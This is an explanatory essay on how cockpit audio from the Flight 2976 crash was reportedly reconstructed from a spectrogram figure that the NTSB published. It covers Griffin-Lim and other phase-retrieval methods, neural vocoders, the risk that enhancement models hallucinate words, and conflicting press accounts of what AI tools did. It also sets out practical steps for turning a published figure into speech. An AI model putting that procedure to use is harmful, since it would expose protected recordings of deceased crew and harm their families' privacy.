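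Some people can read speech from a spectrogram without hearing it. In *On the automatic recognition of continuous speech*, Klatt and Stevens (1973) tried to read 19 unknown sentences this way. On the first pass they missed 10 percent of the speech sounds, got 17 percent wrong and identified another 40 percent only in part. They then used a computer to search a 200-word vocabulary for words that fitted. After many attempts, each of them identified 96 percent of the words, helped greatly by the small vocabulary.

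*Experiments on spectrogram reading* (Zue and Cole, 1979) reports that Victor Zue, who had practised reading spectrograms for years, detected about 97 percent of individual speech sounds, and that his labels agreed with those of trained phoneticians about 85 percent of the time. Few people have this skill, which may be why a published spectrogram looks harmless, but nobody needs it once the picture is converted back into sound.

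### Flight 587 and Flight 2976

An older NTSB report shows why the range of frequencies in a figure matters. American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in Belle Harbor, New York, in November 2001. The NTSB's *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (2002) looked for signs that the airframe had been vibrating or fluttering. A large airliner naturally vibrates at about 5 to 15 Hz, so the investigators filtered out everything above 100 Hz before drawing the spectrograms.

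Hardly any speech remains below 100 Hz. A deep male voice may have its fundamental there, which would show when the person was speaking and at what pitch. The formants are all higher, and without them vowels can't be told apart. The recorder was designed for sounds from 200 Hz to just over 5,000 Hz, so it picked up lower ones only if they were loud. Nobody could reconstruct the crew's words from these spectrograms, however large or sharp the images were.

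The same study contains a graph of the vibration rate, which was generally 6 to 12 Hz. The investigators measured it from background noise above about 2,000 Hz to keep voices and other cockpit sounds from contaminating the measurement. Because they published the rate as points and not as a spectrogram, the graph reveals no speech either.

The report also has charts of the waveforms from three recorder channels, labelled with comments from the transcript. Their scale is too coarse to make them more revealing than a spectrogram, even though a waveform plot contains phase as well as magnitude. If a chart showed 20 seconds of audio across 1,000 pixels, at 16,000 samples a second, each column would cover 320 samples and only the outline of the loudness would be visible.

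Investigators could not have used the 100 Hz filter for Flight 2976, because the ringing was far above 100 Hz. A figure that extended high enough to show it probably covered the formants as well. Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots* gives the length of the recreated audio as 30 seconds, the same as in the invented figure.

The size of the picture is much less certain. In a post quoted by Claburn, Manley wrote of "the megabytes of data encoded in this image". The invented figure would take up 2.7 megabytes uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel, so his remark is consistent with a picture of ordinary size or a much larger one. It is unclear whether he had measured the file. There may also have been several pictures, since NPR's story refers to images in the plural.

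Published accounts do not give the figure's width and height in pixels, the limits of its axes, its colours or its decibel range. They also omit the frame length, which would help to show whether the pilots' pitch survived along with their words, and they do not identify the microphone. On Flight 587, the recorder had separate channels for an overhead cockpit microphone and for each pilot's audio, including a headset microphone. A headset microphone picks up its wearer's voice from close by, with less cockpit noise, so a spectrogram of that channel would give clearer speech than one of the same size made from the overhead microphone.

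## How sound is computed back from a spectrogram

Once a program has turned a picture into a table of magnitudes, it looks for a waveform whose STFT has the same magnitudes. Engineers call this phase retrieval because the phases are the only information still needed to compute the waveform. The best-known method is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published in 1984. According to the technology news site Ars Technica, re-creations like those of Flight 2976 frequently use it, but this does not establish which method produced any particular clip.

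### Magnitudes that match no waveform

An STFT is consistent if some real waveform produces it. An arbitrary table of numbers usually isn't consistent, because overlapping frames share samples and the table may give two different values for the same sample.

The signal (1, 2, 0) from the earlier example has magnitudes 3 and 1 in its first two-sample frame and 2 and 2 in its second. Suppose an error in reading the picture changed the second pair to 5 and 5. Ignoring sign, the first frame's magnitudes allow the shared sample to be only 1 or 2, while the second frame's allow only 0 or 5. No choice of phases can make the two frames agree, so no waveform has these magnitudes.

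Magnitudes read from a published figure are almost certainly somewhat inconsistent, because plotting software has blended or dropped frames and rounded the levels. AudioLabs' teaching notebook *Signal Reconstruction* demonstrates inconsistency with a much cruder change. It sets the middle column of a three-column STFT to zero, computes a waveform from the result, and takes the STFT of that waveform. The middle column is no longer zero, because the outer frames cover some of the same samples as the middle one.

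The realistic aim is therefore a waveform whose magnitudes are as close as possible to the target. Even with perfect magnitudes, finding the true phases is hard. In *Efficient Neural and Numerical Methods for High-Quality Online Speech Spectrogram Inversion*, Fernandez, Azcarreta and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical methods mostly produce an estimate.

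### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

The algorithm starts from a guess and improves it by converting back and forth between waveform and STFT:

1. Give every entry in the table a phase, either zero or random.
2. Reverse the Fourier transform of each frame, and average the overlapping frames into one waveform.
3. Take the STFT of that waveform.
4. Keep the new phases, but replace the new magnitudes with the target ones.
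5. Repeat from step 2 until the result stops changing or a set number of rounds is over, then compute the waveform one last time.

*RIPPLE* (2026), a paper on generating phases for multi-channel audio, condenses a round into one line:

$$\phi^{(k+1)}=\angle\,\mathcal F\{\mathcal F^{-1}\{m\,e^{i\phi^{(k)}}\}\}$$

Here m is the table of target magnitudes, φ⁽ᵏ⁾ the phases after k rounds, 𝓕 the STFT and 𝓕⁻¹ the conversion back to a waveform. The angle sign means taking only the phases.

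Aalto University's textbook explains that each conversion lets information leak between neighbouring entries, which spreads out and dilutes anything inconsistent.

Step 2 is an ordinary average if the window is flat, but a curved window gives more weight to samples near the middle of a frame. The formula is the same one that recovers a signal exactly from a full STFT. AudioLabs notes that Griffin and Lim showed that this formula produces the waveform whose STFT is closest to the table, measured by the sum of squared differences.

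The algorithm reduces the squared error between the magnitudes of the current waveform and the target:

$$E(x)=\sum_{r,k}\bigl(|X(r,k)|-M(r,k)\bigr)^2$$

X is the STFT of the waveform x, M is the table of target magnitudes, r is the frame and k is the frequency bin. Griffin and Lim proved in 1984 that the error E never rises from one round to the next. Step 2 finds the consistent STFT nearest to the current table. Step 4 then finds the table nearest to that STFT that has the target magnitudes, because keeping a complex number's phase is the smallest change that gives it a new magnitude. Neither step can increase the distance between the two tables, and after step 4 the square of that distance equals E.

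They also proved that the waveforms approach critical points of the error, where a tiny change to the waveform brings no first-order improvement. The proof doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best waveform. *GLA-Grad++* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, describes the guarantee as convergence to a local minimum, which is better than everything close to it but possibly much worse than the best waveform.

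*A Fast Griffin-Lim Algorithm* (Perraudin, Balazs and Søndergaard, 2013) explains the difficulty geometrically. The algorithm moves back and forth between two sets, the consistent tables and the tables with the target magnitudes, to find a table in both. This would always work if both sets were convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stayed inside the set. The second set isn't convex. For example, 3 and −3 both have magnitude 3, but the number halfway between them is 0, which doesn't.

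### A run that stops at the wrong answer

The signal (1, 2, 0) is short enough to work through by hand, starting with every phase at zero. As before, magnitudes of 3 and 1 then give (2, 1) for the first frame, and magnitudes of 2 and 2 give (2, 0) for the second. The sample the frames share is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Averaging the two values gives 1.5, so the waveform is (2, 1.5, 0).

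The STFT of this waveform has entries 3.5 and 0.5 in the first frame, and 1.5 and 1.5 in the second. All four are positive, so every phase is still zero. Restoring the target magnitudes gives the same table that the round started with, so further rounds change nothing. Each of the four magnitudes is wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The right phases differ only in the second entry of the first frame, which has a phase of 180 degrees. The entries of that frame are then 3 and −1, and the frame becomes (1, 2). The second frame is still (2, 0), so both frames have 2 as the shared sample and the error is 0.

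The algorithm never accepts a larger error, so it can't leave the local minimum at (2, 1.5, 0) to reach (1, 2, 0). On the straight line between the two points, the error rises from 1 to 4/3, where the first two samples are equal, before falling to 0.

The result therefore depends heavily on the starting guess. In two-sample frames, the entries of a real signal are always positive or negative numbers, so each of the four phases is either 0 or 180 degrees, which allows 16 starting guesses. Only the two that are already right, for (1, 2, 0) and its negative, end with no error. The other 14 end with an error of at least 1.

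Such short frames exaggerate the problem. In longer frames, most phases can take any angle, so the algorithm can improve a poor guess little by little, though it can still get stuck in a local minimum. In an example from Aalto University, the algorithm started from random phases and tried to reconstruct two pure tones, each 400 samples long. It recovered the tone of about 35 cycles decently but got stuck on the one with fewer than three.

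librosa also starts from random phases by default, and runs 32 rounds. Two people who use the same software on the same table of magnitudes can therefore get slightly different audio, unless they fix the random numbers.

Another way to avoid local minima is to restate the task as a convex problem. Sun and Smith (2012) did this in *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* and got better reconstructions than with Griffin-Lim. The method requires too much computation for ordinary audio, because the number of unknowns is roughly the square of the number of samples. Thirty seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second would involve about 230 billion unknowns. Perraudin and colleagues judged such methods unsuitable for signals longer than 128 samples, which is 8 milliseconds at that rate.

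### Why results sound hollow or metallic

Wrong phases are audible mainly because they make overlapping frames interfere with each other. If two frames contain the same wave at equal strength but 120 degrees apart, their average has half the strength. At 180 degrees, they cancel completely. The cancellation varies with frequency and time, which gives many reconstructions a hollow sound, as if the speaker were talking through a pipe.

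Wrong phases also make voices sound blurred or reverberant. In a vowel, the harmonics line up once per cycle of the vocal folds and produce a short pulse, but wrong phases spread the pulse's energy over the whole cycle. Phase errors that last several frames can also add faint tones, which listeners often describe as metallic.

Reconstructed speech can still be intelligible. An Aalto University textbook includes a speech recording reconstructed with 32 rounds of Griffin-Lim, using 30-millisecond frames that overlapped by half. It describes the distortion as relatively easy to hear but the overall quality as good.

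Skores noted echoes in one clip of Flight 2976. Phase errors, another part of the processing, or reflections in the cockpit could have caused them, so the echoes aren't enough to identify the method.

A reconstruction can sound good even when its waveform is very different from the original. Průša, Balazs and Søndergaard (2016) explain in *A Non-iterative Method for (Re)Construction of Phase from STFT Magnitude* that this happens because the phase error can vary from frame to frame and from one frequency to another. Researchers therefore often measure how closely the reconstruction's magnitudes match the target, or use programs that predict listeners' ratings.

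### Faster methods and the overlap they need

Perraudin and colleagues sped up Griffin-Lim by carrying each change further. If the table is t_(n−1) after one round and t_n after the next, their version starts the following round from

$$c_n=t_n+\alpha\,(t_n-t_{n-1})$$

With α = 0, this is the original algorithm. They found that values just below 1 worked best and chose 0.99, which is also librosa's default. Over 10,000 rounds starting from zero phases, the fast version improved more quickly than the original and reached smaller errors, and it recovered one 400-sample test signal perfectly. The original's proof of convergence no longer applies, though, and the error can rise between rounds. The estimate in the three-sample example stops changing after the first round, so the extra step has no change to extend and doesn't help.

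Single-pass spectrogram inversion estimates phase without repeated rounds. It finds the peaks in each frame, treats each as a steady tone and calculates how far the tone's phase advances before the next frame. A 1,010 Hz tone completes 8.08 cycles in a hop of 128 samples at 16,000 samples a second, so its phase advances by 0.08 of a cycle, or about 29 degrees. Entries near a peak take their phase from that peak. The steady-tone assumption suits a sustained vowel or a warning tone, but not a "t" or an "s", because those sounds have no steady peaks.

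The third approach, phase-gradient heap integration, uses the relationship between phase and magnitude mentioned earlier. For a bell-shaped Gaussian window, Průša and colleagues give it as

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\omega}=-\lambda\,\frac{\partial\log M}{\partial t},\qquad \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial t}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\partial\log M}{\partial\omega}+2\pi\omega$$

where φ is the phase, M the magnitude, t the time, ω the frequency and λ a number that sets the window's width. The slopes of the magnitudes thus give the slopes of the phases. At the peak of a steady tone, the magnitude is level across frequency, the first term of the second equation vanishes and the phase simply advances at the tone's own rate, just as the single-pass method assumes. Unlike that method, the equations also cover clicks and gliding pitches.

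The program sets the phase of the strongest entry to zero and works outwards by adding up slopes, always continuing from the strongest entry it has reached. Very weak entries get random phases because their slopes are unreliable. The equations are exact only for a continuous STFT, so wide gaps between frames introduce errors.

Průša and colleagues compared the two non-iterative methods on 61 minutes of speech by one man and one woman, with frames overlapping by 87.5 percent. The average error in the magnitudes was −27.4 decibels (about 4 percent of the target's size) for the phase-gradient method and −16.8 decibels (about 15 percent) for the single-pass method. The best iterative methods needed about 20 rounds to match the phase-gradient result. The best results overall came from iterative methods that started with the phase-gradient method's phases instead of zeros.

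*Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak, 2021) measured how much overlap each method needs, using 128 speech clips by a single speaker. It expressed overlap as redundancy, the number of frequencies per frame divided by the hop. When a frame has as many frequencies as samples, a redundancy of 4 means 75 percent overlap, 8 means 87.5 percent and 32 means about 97 percent.

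| Method | Redundancy for best quality | Redundancy for speed | Quality on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Griffin-Lim | 8, with 300 rounds | 8, with 50 rounds | Very good at 100 rounds |
| Phase gradient | 32 | 16 | Distortion imperceptible at 32 |
| Single pass | 8 | 4 | Moderate to large distortion at best |

The quality ratings come from a program that estimates how a listener would judge the sound and from how closely the magnitudes match. At a redundancy of 4 or less, fast Griffin-Lim did better than the phase-gradient method. Windows of around 35 milliseconds worked well for speech, and all three methods did badly with very short or very long windows.

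These results favour Griffin-Lim for anyone working from a picture. The invented figure in the previous section came from a table with a redundancy of 4, but the figure's columns are 320 samples apart. With 512-sample frames, that is a redundancy of 1.6, lower than any Marafioti and colleagues tested. A program can add columns by interpolation, but they contain no new measurements and may not be consistent with the real ones.

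The choice of method may also matter less when the magnitudes are inaccurate. Průša and colleagues tried several algorithms on spectrograms they had altered to raise or lower the pitch. In informal listening, they noticed little difference between the results, except that the single-pass method added "echo-like" effects.

### Learned phase estimation

Many sets of phases fit a coarse or inexact spectrogram about equally well, so it helps to know which are typical of speech. A neural network can learn this from recordings, where the true phases are available.

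Training a network to output phases directly is awkward because angles wrap around. Phases of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, but as numbers they are 358 apart. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Complex Speech Spectrograms* (2025) calls this a major obstacle and describes two ways around it. A network can estimate the complex entries of the STFT, or it can estimate how the phase changes between neighbouring entries, and a second stage then assembles the phases.

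Fernandez and colleagues used the second approach with a network of only about 8,000 adjustable numbers, about one-thirtieth the size of its predecessor. They trained it on 364 hours of English speech from 921 speakers in the LibriSpeech collection and tested it on 50 other recordings, with frames overlapping by 75 percent. The resulting audio scored close to audio computed with the true phases on both quality and intelligibility, so a small model can learn useful regularities in speech phases.

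*Global Rotation Equivariant Phase Modeling for Speech Enhancement with Deep Magnitude-Phase Interaction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed for accuracy, in which turning every phase by the same angle doesn't change the relations between phases. This design reduced the error in the estimated phases by about 20 percent in the paper's phase retrieval test.

Shi, Welker and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison with Griffin-Lim in *EffVOC*. Their network is a neural vocoder, which produces the waveform directly instead of estimating phases first. They trained it on about 36 hours of English speech from the VCTK collection and tested it on eight speakers who were not in the training data. They used 20-millisecond frames with 75 percent overlap at 16,000 samples a second. Listeners rated 160 files for each method on a five-point scale, with eight ratings per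 file.

| Audio | PESQ score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.64 | 4.20 |
| EffVOC, largest version | 4.31 | 4.17 |
| Griffin-Lim, 100 rounds | 4.34 | 3.95 |
| DiffPhase | 4.49 | not tested |
| BAPEN | 4.47 | not tested |

PESQ is a program that compares a reconstruction with the original and predicts how people would rate the reconstruction. DiffPhase and BAPEN are earlier neural networks for phase retrieval, and Shi and colleagues took both networks' scores from the BAPEN paper.

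Listeners preferred EffVOC to Griffin-Lim even though Griffin-Lim's PESQ score was very slightly higher, which is a reason not to rely on PESQ alone. With exact magnitudes and enough overlap, Griffin-Lim, a 1984 method that uses no training data, scored 3.95, within 0.25 points of the original recordings, by processing each recording as a whole. A version limited to a 20-millisecond delay, which a live call would require but reconstructing a 30-second clip does not, scored only 2.44. Much of the recent research is about closing that gap.

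All of these tests used exact magnitudes computed from recordings of people reading aloud. Reconstructing noisy cockpit audio from coloured pixels is much harder, and a network trained on read sentences has had little exposure to alarms or engine noise.

New systems also combine the older Griffin-Lim algorithm with trained networks. *GLA-Grad++* uses it to guide a diffusion model, which generates speech by removing noise step by step, and *RIPPLE* uses the phases it estimates as the starting point for a generative network. Other systems still use Griffin-Lim alone. *Structured Spectral Compression based Low-Bitrate Secure Speech Communications for Internet of Things* (2026) uses it instead of neural vocoders to restore compressed speech because it is simpler and needs no training.

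## What the AI tools did, according to public accounts

John McElhone is the only named person known to have described reconstructing the Flight 2976 audio himself. He said AI helped him write code that used existing tools. Several other accounts describe AI as fabricating or cloning the pilots' voices, but none identifies anyone who used it that way.

### Three jobs for an AI tool

The AI may have only written and run ordinary signal-processing code. In that case, the sound comes from a method such as Griffin-Lim and would be the same if a person had written the code. A commenter on an online forum compared calling such audio AI-made to calling a note-taking app AI-powered because its developer used an AI tool to build it.

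An AI tool might also find the edges of the plot in the picture, read the axis labels and match colours to decibels. Mistakes in these steps change the sound, but the program still works from the picture.

A neural vocoder generates speech from both the spectrogram and what it has learned about speech. Voice cloning needs only words to speak and samples of the person's voice, not a spectrogram. Either method can add speech sounds to a clip that aren't in the spectrogram.

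A single clip could involve more than one of these, so "made with AI" says little about how closely the audio follows the picture.

### The people who tried it

McElhone runs a small company that makes electrical turbines, and he often uses AI tools to write code. In the NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, he said he knew nothing about audio but had worked out the conversion in about ten minutes. "The AI is just using tools that already exist," he said. He was sure somebody could do the same by writing code by hand, but it would take "much, much longer". He did not put his audio online, so it cannot be among the clips that spread on X and Reddit, and the public cannot judge its quality. The story does not identify his AI tool or the method his code used.

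According to Engadget, Ars Technica reported that a user on X had reconstructed the audio in ten minutes with Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and running code. The user may be McElhone, in which case both reports of a ten-minute job describe the same attempt. The ten minutes is the user's own estimate, and it is unclear whether it includes finding the file, extracting the image and any failed attempts.

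Both reports fit AI as a programmer. Neither mentions a model that generates speech, although Codex could have written a program that ran one.

### What the NTSB said about the tools

In its 21 May statement, the NTSB attributed the reconstructions to "advances in image recognition and computational methods", without mentioning AI or the transcript. Knudson, the agency's spokesman, later said in a statement to NPR that the agency had become aware that AI "may allow" people to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio from such images. The agency did not identify a tool or describe how anyone made a particular clip in either statement.

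"Image recognition" usually means software that identifies what is in a picture, which decoding a spectrogram figure hardly requires. A program can look up each pixel's colour on a scale, and a person can type in the axis limits in a few seconds. An AI model that accepts images could read the labels instead, but no public account describes anyone using one for this. The agency may have used the phrase loosely to mean turning a picture into data.

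Engadget found it unclear what the agency planned to do to "examine the scope of the issue and evaluate solutions", as promised in the statement, but did not dispute the description of the tools.

### Descriptions without a first-hand source

TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that people had used the spectrogram together with the transcript. No public account explains how they used the transcript. Someone might only have compared the finished audio with it, as a commenter on Slashdot's *NTSB Wants PDF Removed After It Exposed Final Cockpit Audio* apparently did before saying that the two matched. Someone might also have given the transcript to a speech generator, in which case the words in the clip would have come from the NTSB's text rather than the spectrogram.

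The aviation magazine FLYING suggested something like the second use. Godlewski's article, *NTSB: UPS Cockpit Voice Recordings Fabricated With AI*, describes people using AI to reconstruct audio from sound spectrum imagery. However, the photo caption attributes to the NTSB the claim that individuals used AI to "animate the crash transcripts". Neither that claim nor the headline's word "fabricated" appears in the agency's statement.

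Outright claims of voice cloning have even less evidence behind them. A summary by Lihh27, *NTSB suspends public accident database access after AI voice cloning*, attributes the audio to "internet sleuths" with voice-cloning tools but names none of them. AI Productivity's *AI Reconstructed Dead Pilots' Voices from Public NTSB Spectrograms* credits unnamed "researchers", but that word poorly describes the only maker whose occupation is public.

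Smits (2026), in *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations*, first describes the clips as reverse-engineered from the spectrogram and "not fabricated from scratch", then calls them fabricated and synthetic. He also gets the timeline wrong. He writes that the clips spread in the days after the crash, but they appeared six months later, and he treats the preliminary report as still to come, although the NTSB had already published it. Smits reasonably warns that pilots' voices often appear in training videos and interviews, which could provide samples for a convincing fake, but he gives no evidence that anyone collected samples of this crew.

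*AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, lists the AI system's task as "content generation", but its AI-generated explanation describes the process as image recognition and signal processing. The page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

| Account | What the AI did | How the source knows |
|---|---|---|
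| McElhone, in Michigan Public | Helped write code that used existing tools | Made a reconstruction himself |
| X user, in Engadget | Served as a coding tool (Codex) | Said he or she made one; Engadget repeats Ars Technica |
| NTSB | Unspecified; "image recognition and computational methods" | Does not explain |
| TechCrunch | Unspecified; people used the picture and the transcript | Press report |
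| Godlewski | Reconstructed audio from images; "animated" transcripts in the caption | Cites the NTSB, whose statement mentions neither AI nor transcripts |
| OECD | Signal processing, listed as content generation | AI-generated text about news reports |
| Smits | Reverse-engineered audio; also "fabricated" it | Attributes claims to the NTSB |
| Lihh27 | Cloned voices | Names nobody who did it |

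Sources closer to someone who did the work describe it as more ordinary. That counts against the cloning stories, but the evidence comes from at most two reports, and neither maker can speak for everyone who posted a clip.

Code or a list of steps from someone who made a reconstruction would be better evidence, but neither has come to light. In the public replies preserved with a copy of the NTSB post on X, people argue about privacy and the closure of the dockets, but nobody gives a method. Accounts of Manley's video cover why investigators made the spectrograms, and a Slashdot commenter cites him as saying that converting such a picture to sound is a very old technique that doesn't need AI. None of these accounts gives the steps for the Flight 2976 image. Another reader in the Slashdot thread asked which tool people had used and got no answer.

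No known first-hand account documents voice cloning or explains what anyone did with the transcript. Someone may still have cloned the voices for one of the clips, since most of the people who made them have not said how they did it.

### Did the method need AI?

Someone could argue that AI caused the event because the method needs AI, because AI supplied information missing from the spectrogram, or because AI let people do something they could not have done before. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

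Homendy referred to "emerging technology", which suggests that the method itself was new. Claburn replied that emerging "here means at least forty-two years ago", citing the 1984 paper by Griffin and Lim, and Jalopnik made the same objection. The date is good evidence that the method was not new, but it is not quite enough, because the 1984 algorithm starts from a table of magnitudes and people in May 2026 started from a figure in a PDF.

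Software that turns images into sound was also public long before 2026. A Slashdot commenter pointed to ARSS, a program of this kind from about 2008, and Feaster described playing printed speech spectrograms with similar software in 2009. A more recent example is a short Python script from a GitHub project, which a user named gfbati had copied to the code-sharing site Hugging Face by November 2024. The script takes a PNG image of a spectrogram, converts pixel values between 0 and 255 back into levels, and estimates the phases with single-pass inversion. The user can enter the top of the level scale.

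Code for the remaining step, from magnitudes to sound, was even easier to find:

- timsainb (2016), in *Spectrograms, mel scaling, and Inversion demo in jupyter/ipython*, put a worked demonstration on GitHub in October 2016, and other users have made 66 copies of it.
- Microsoft offers a toolbox, online by June 2024, that finds the waveform whose spectrogram is most like a given one.
- *griffin lim*, a Python version of the 1984 method online by May 2024, comes with an example that runs on an audio file.
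- Aalto University prints the whole procedure as a few lines of code in its textbook, and librosa provides it as a single function.

The method therefore did not need AI, but public code doesn't turn a figure in a report into speech without extra work. The script gfbati copied is written for a picture in which every pixel is part of the spectrogram, while a published figure also has margins, labels and usually a colour scale.

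The invented figure from earlier, 1,500 pixels wide and 600 high, shows what remains to be done. Someone has to crop it, convert its colours into magnitudes and average its 600 rows into 257 frequency bins. The result is a table of 257 rows and 1,500 columns, which librosa's function will accept. Unless the user specifies otherwise, the function assumes 512-sample frames with a hop of a quarter of a frame, or 128 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, the output lasts about

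$$\frac{1500\times128}{16000}=12\text{ seconds}$$

The figure covers 30 seconds, so everyone would talk two and a half times too fast. Setting the hop to 320 samples fixes this.

An audio programmer would recognise the mistake at once. Someone who had never heard of a hop could still hear that the speech was too fast and tell a coding tool, which could then change the setting. McElhone has not published his steps, but this kind of help would explain how someone with no knowledge of audio could finish in ten minutes.

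### Did AI supply what the picture lacked?

Codex is a tool that writes programs. If it writes one that runs Griffin-Lim, that program adds no knowledge of how people speak and can't restore frequencies that the figure left out. Another forum commenter confused Codex with a model that generates sound, presuming that the maker had used Codex because the image alone would not have had enough resolution.

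A trained network can add such knowledge, and a coding tool could download and run one without the user paying much attention. McElhone's remark about existing tools suggests that he most likely used Griffin-Lim or something similar, but he could also have used a neural vocoder, since those existed too. His code would show which method he used for his own audio. The method used for the posted clips is also unknown, because no account from their makers describes how they processed the picture.

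A spectrogram of ordinary resolution can preserve intelligible speech, and people recovered phrases from cruder images decades ago. The fact that listeners could make out words therefore does not show that AI filled them in.

### Did AI put the task within reach?

The claim with the most support is that AI made the reconstruction easier. Claburn mocked the idea that the technology was new, but wrote that machine learning models had "undoubtedly lowered the technical barriers". Engadget also reports that AI made the job easier, while Jalopnik credits only "modern tools". McElhone did it without an audio background. The Slashdot commenter who cited Manley describes a smaller contribution, "a bit less work" in preparing the data and writing the code. That may be right for a specialist, but AI seems to have saved McElhone much more work.

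Still, he said that "somebody" could do it by hand, so he was not claiming that the task was impossible without AI. He did not say whether he could have learned to do it himself, or would have bothered. More people will follow up a passing curiosity if it takes ten minutes than if it takes a weekend, even if all of them could manage the longer job.

Speed mattered less for whether any clip would appear. The docket was open from Tuesday morning until some time before Thursday afternoon, long enough for an experienced audio programmer to write the code by hand. Anyone who had saved the PDF could also keep working after the NTSB took its files offline. AI probably led more people to try and produced the first results sooner, but one specialist working without it could have prompted the same response from the agency.

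The one good reason to give AI more credit is that someone might have been expected to do the conversion sooner if it was already easy. The agency had published this type of material for years, and the software to convert it had been public for more than a decade, yet Michigan Public describes the Flight 2976 audio as the first such leak in decades.

However, other things besides AI coding tools were also new in May 2026. Manley's post drew attention to the image during a widely covered hearing. Older spectrograms may also have been less useful, like those for Flight 587, which stopped at 100 Hz. A count of people who made clips without AI coding tools would help separate the effect of the tools from that of the publicity, but nobody has published one.

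## Recovered speech, repaired speech and imitated voices

The speech in a clip of Flight 2976 may be recovered, repaired or imitated. In recovered speech, all the content comes from the published spectrogram, which phase retrieval turns into sound. In repaired speech, a trained model also fills in or replaces sounds that the spectrogram or the cockpit noise obscured, using patterns learned from other people's recordings. Imitated speech comes from voice cloning, in which a model generates the words of a transcript in a voice copied from samples.

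One clip can mix recovered, repaired and imitated speech, but each can go wrong in a different way. Recovered speech is usually harder to understand than the original. Repaired speech can be clear but have the wrong words. Imitated speech can have every word right and still give no evidence of how the crew sounded.

### How errors get in

The Griffin-Lim algorithm can't insert a word, but lost sound can turn one word into another. If a figure's colour scale cuts off faint sounds, "stop" may come out as "top", though most of the damage is easy to hear.

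A neural vocoder often has to estimate more than the phases. Di Giorgi, Levy and Sharp (2022) explain in *Mel Spectrogram Inversion with Stable Pitch* that vocoders typically start from a mel spectrogram, which groups frequencies into bands that get wider as frequency rises. The vocoder must also fill in the detail lost in this grouping. Their tests reduced the 1,025 frequency bins in each 2,048-sample frame to 96 bands. Someone who feeds a published figure to such a vocoder may therefore discard detail that the figure preserved and have the network estimate it instead. A network that estimates only the phases and keeps the figure's magnitudes produces something much closer to recovered speech.

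Wrong guesses can also affect sounds other than words. Di Giorgi and colleagues trained several speech vocoders on music and found that sustained notes came out with unsteady pitch. A reconstructed warning tone, or the unexplained ringing on Flight 2976, could also have unsteady pitch for this reason.

Someone might try to clean up a rough reconstruction with a speech enhancement model, which reduces the noise in recorded speech. Discriminative models estimate the clean signal directly from the noisy one. Generative models produce new speech that resembles the clean recordings in their training data, so they can insert a clear word where the input had only noise. *PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the words linguistic hallucination and a change in the voice acoustic hallucination.

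They measured both on 1,000 clips of people reading aloud, mixed with noise that ranged from louder than the speech to much quieter. About half the clips also had added room echo. A speech recogniser transcribed each model's output, and the researchers calculated the word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of words in the true text. If the true sentence is "close the left door now" and the output is "clothes left door is now", there are three errors, one of each type, in five words, so the rate is 60 percent. Other programs predicted how natural a listener would find the speech and scored how closely the voice matched the original speaker's, on a scale where the original scores 1.

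| Audio | Predicted naturalness | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 3.26 | 2.60% | 1.00 |
| Noisy input | 1.44 | 14.35% | 0.77 |
| TF-GridNet (discriminative) | 2.62 | 9.93% | 0.80 |
| PASE (generative) | 3.09 | 7.49% | 0.80 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 (commercial) | 4.09 | 21.32% | 0.60 |
| FlowSE (generative) | 1.74 | 30.13% | 0.57 |
| LLaSE-G1 (generative) | 3.17 | 36.58% | 0.42 |
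| StoRM (generative) | 2.55 | 45.94% | 0.63 |

Speech from Adobe's tool had the highest predicted naturalness, above even the clean originals, but it had about 50 percent more word errors than the noisy audio the tool started from. PASE, the researchers' own model, shows that generative repair can reduce errors. It builds on a network that had already learned the sound patterns of speech by predicting hidden stretches of recordings. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the word error rate rose to 38.62 percent, while predicted naturalness, at 3.20, stayed close to that of the clean recordings. These word error rates include missing words as well as invented ones.

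A system can also reproduce the right words in the wrong voice. In another test, Rong and colleagues gave PASE's vocoder only phonetic information, and its output had 7.62 percent of words wrong and a speaker similarity of 0.57. Adding acoustic detail barely changed the word error rate but raised the similarity to 0.80.

Human listeners can prefer the less faithful version too. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested systems on 900 clips in six languages, half of them real recordings. Listeners gave a purely generative system the best rating, 3.69, compared with 3.24 for the overall winner, a discriminative model, and 2.13 for the unprocessed audio. But a speech recogniser got 67.87 percent of characters right in the generative system's output, down from 73.41 percent before processing. Speaker similarity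 fell from 0.55 to 0.47, the lowest score in the competition. Listeners rated only English clips, and the system did especially badly in Japanese, which was not in its training data, so the loss of accuracy in English may have been smaller.

In the worst cases, generative models produce speech-like gibberish. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) reports that this tends to happen when the input is severely degraded or ambiguous. Speech reconstructed from a spectrogram image of noisy cockpit audio would probably fit that description. None of these experiments used audio reconstructed from an image. Such audio has phase errors and missing frequencies that most enhancement models weren't trained on, so their error rates on it could well be higher.

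*RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for voice cloning systems, scores their output for speaker similarity and for word errors against the intended text. A system can score perfectly on both and still get the timing and emotion wrong, because the text doesn't contain them.

### Two uses of a transcript

Anyone who made or played a clip could have read the NTSB's transcript first. A cloning program can use the transcript as a script, and a repair model can accept it with the noisy audio and favour its words wherever the sound is unclear. If the software took words from the transcript, a match between the clip and the transcript would not show that the speech was recovered from the spectrogram. The Slashdot commenter who found that the audio matched the transcript would have found the same match in a cloned clip.

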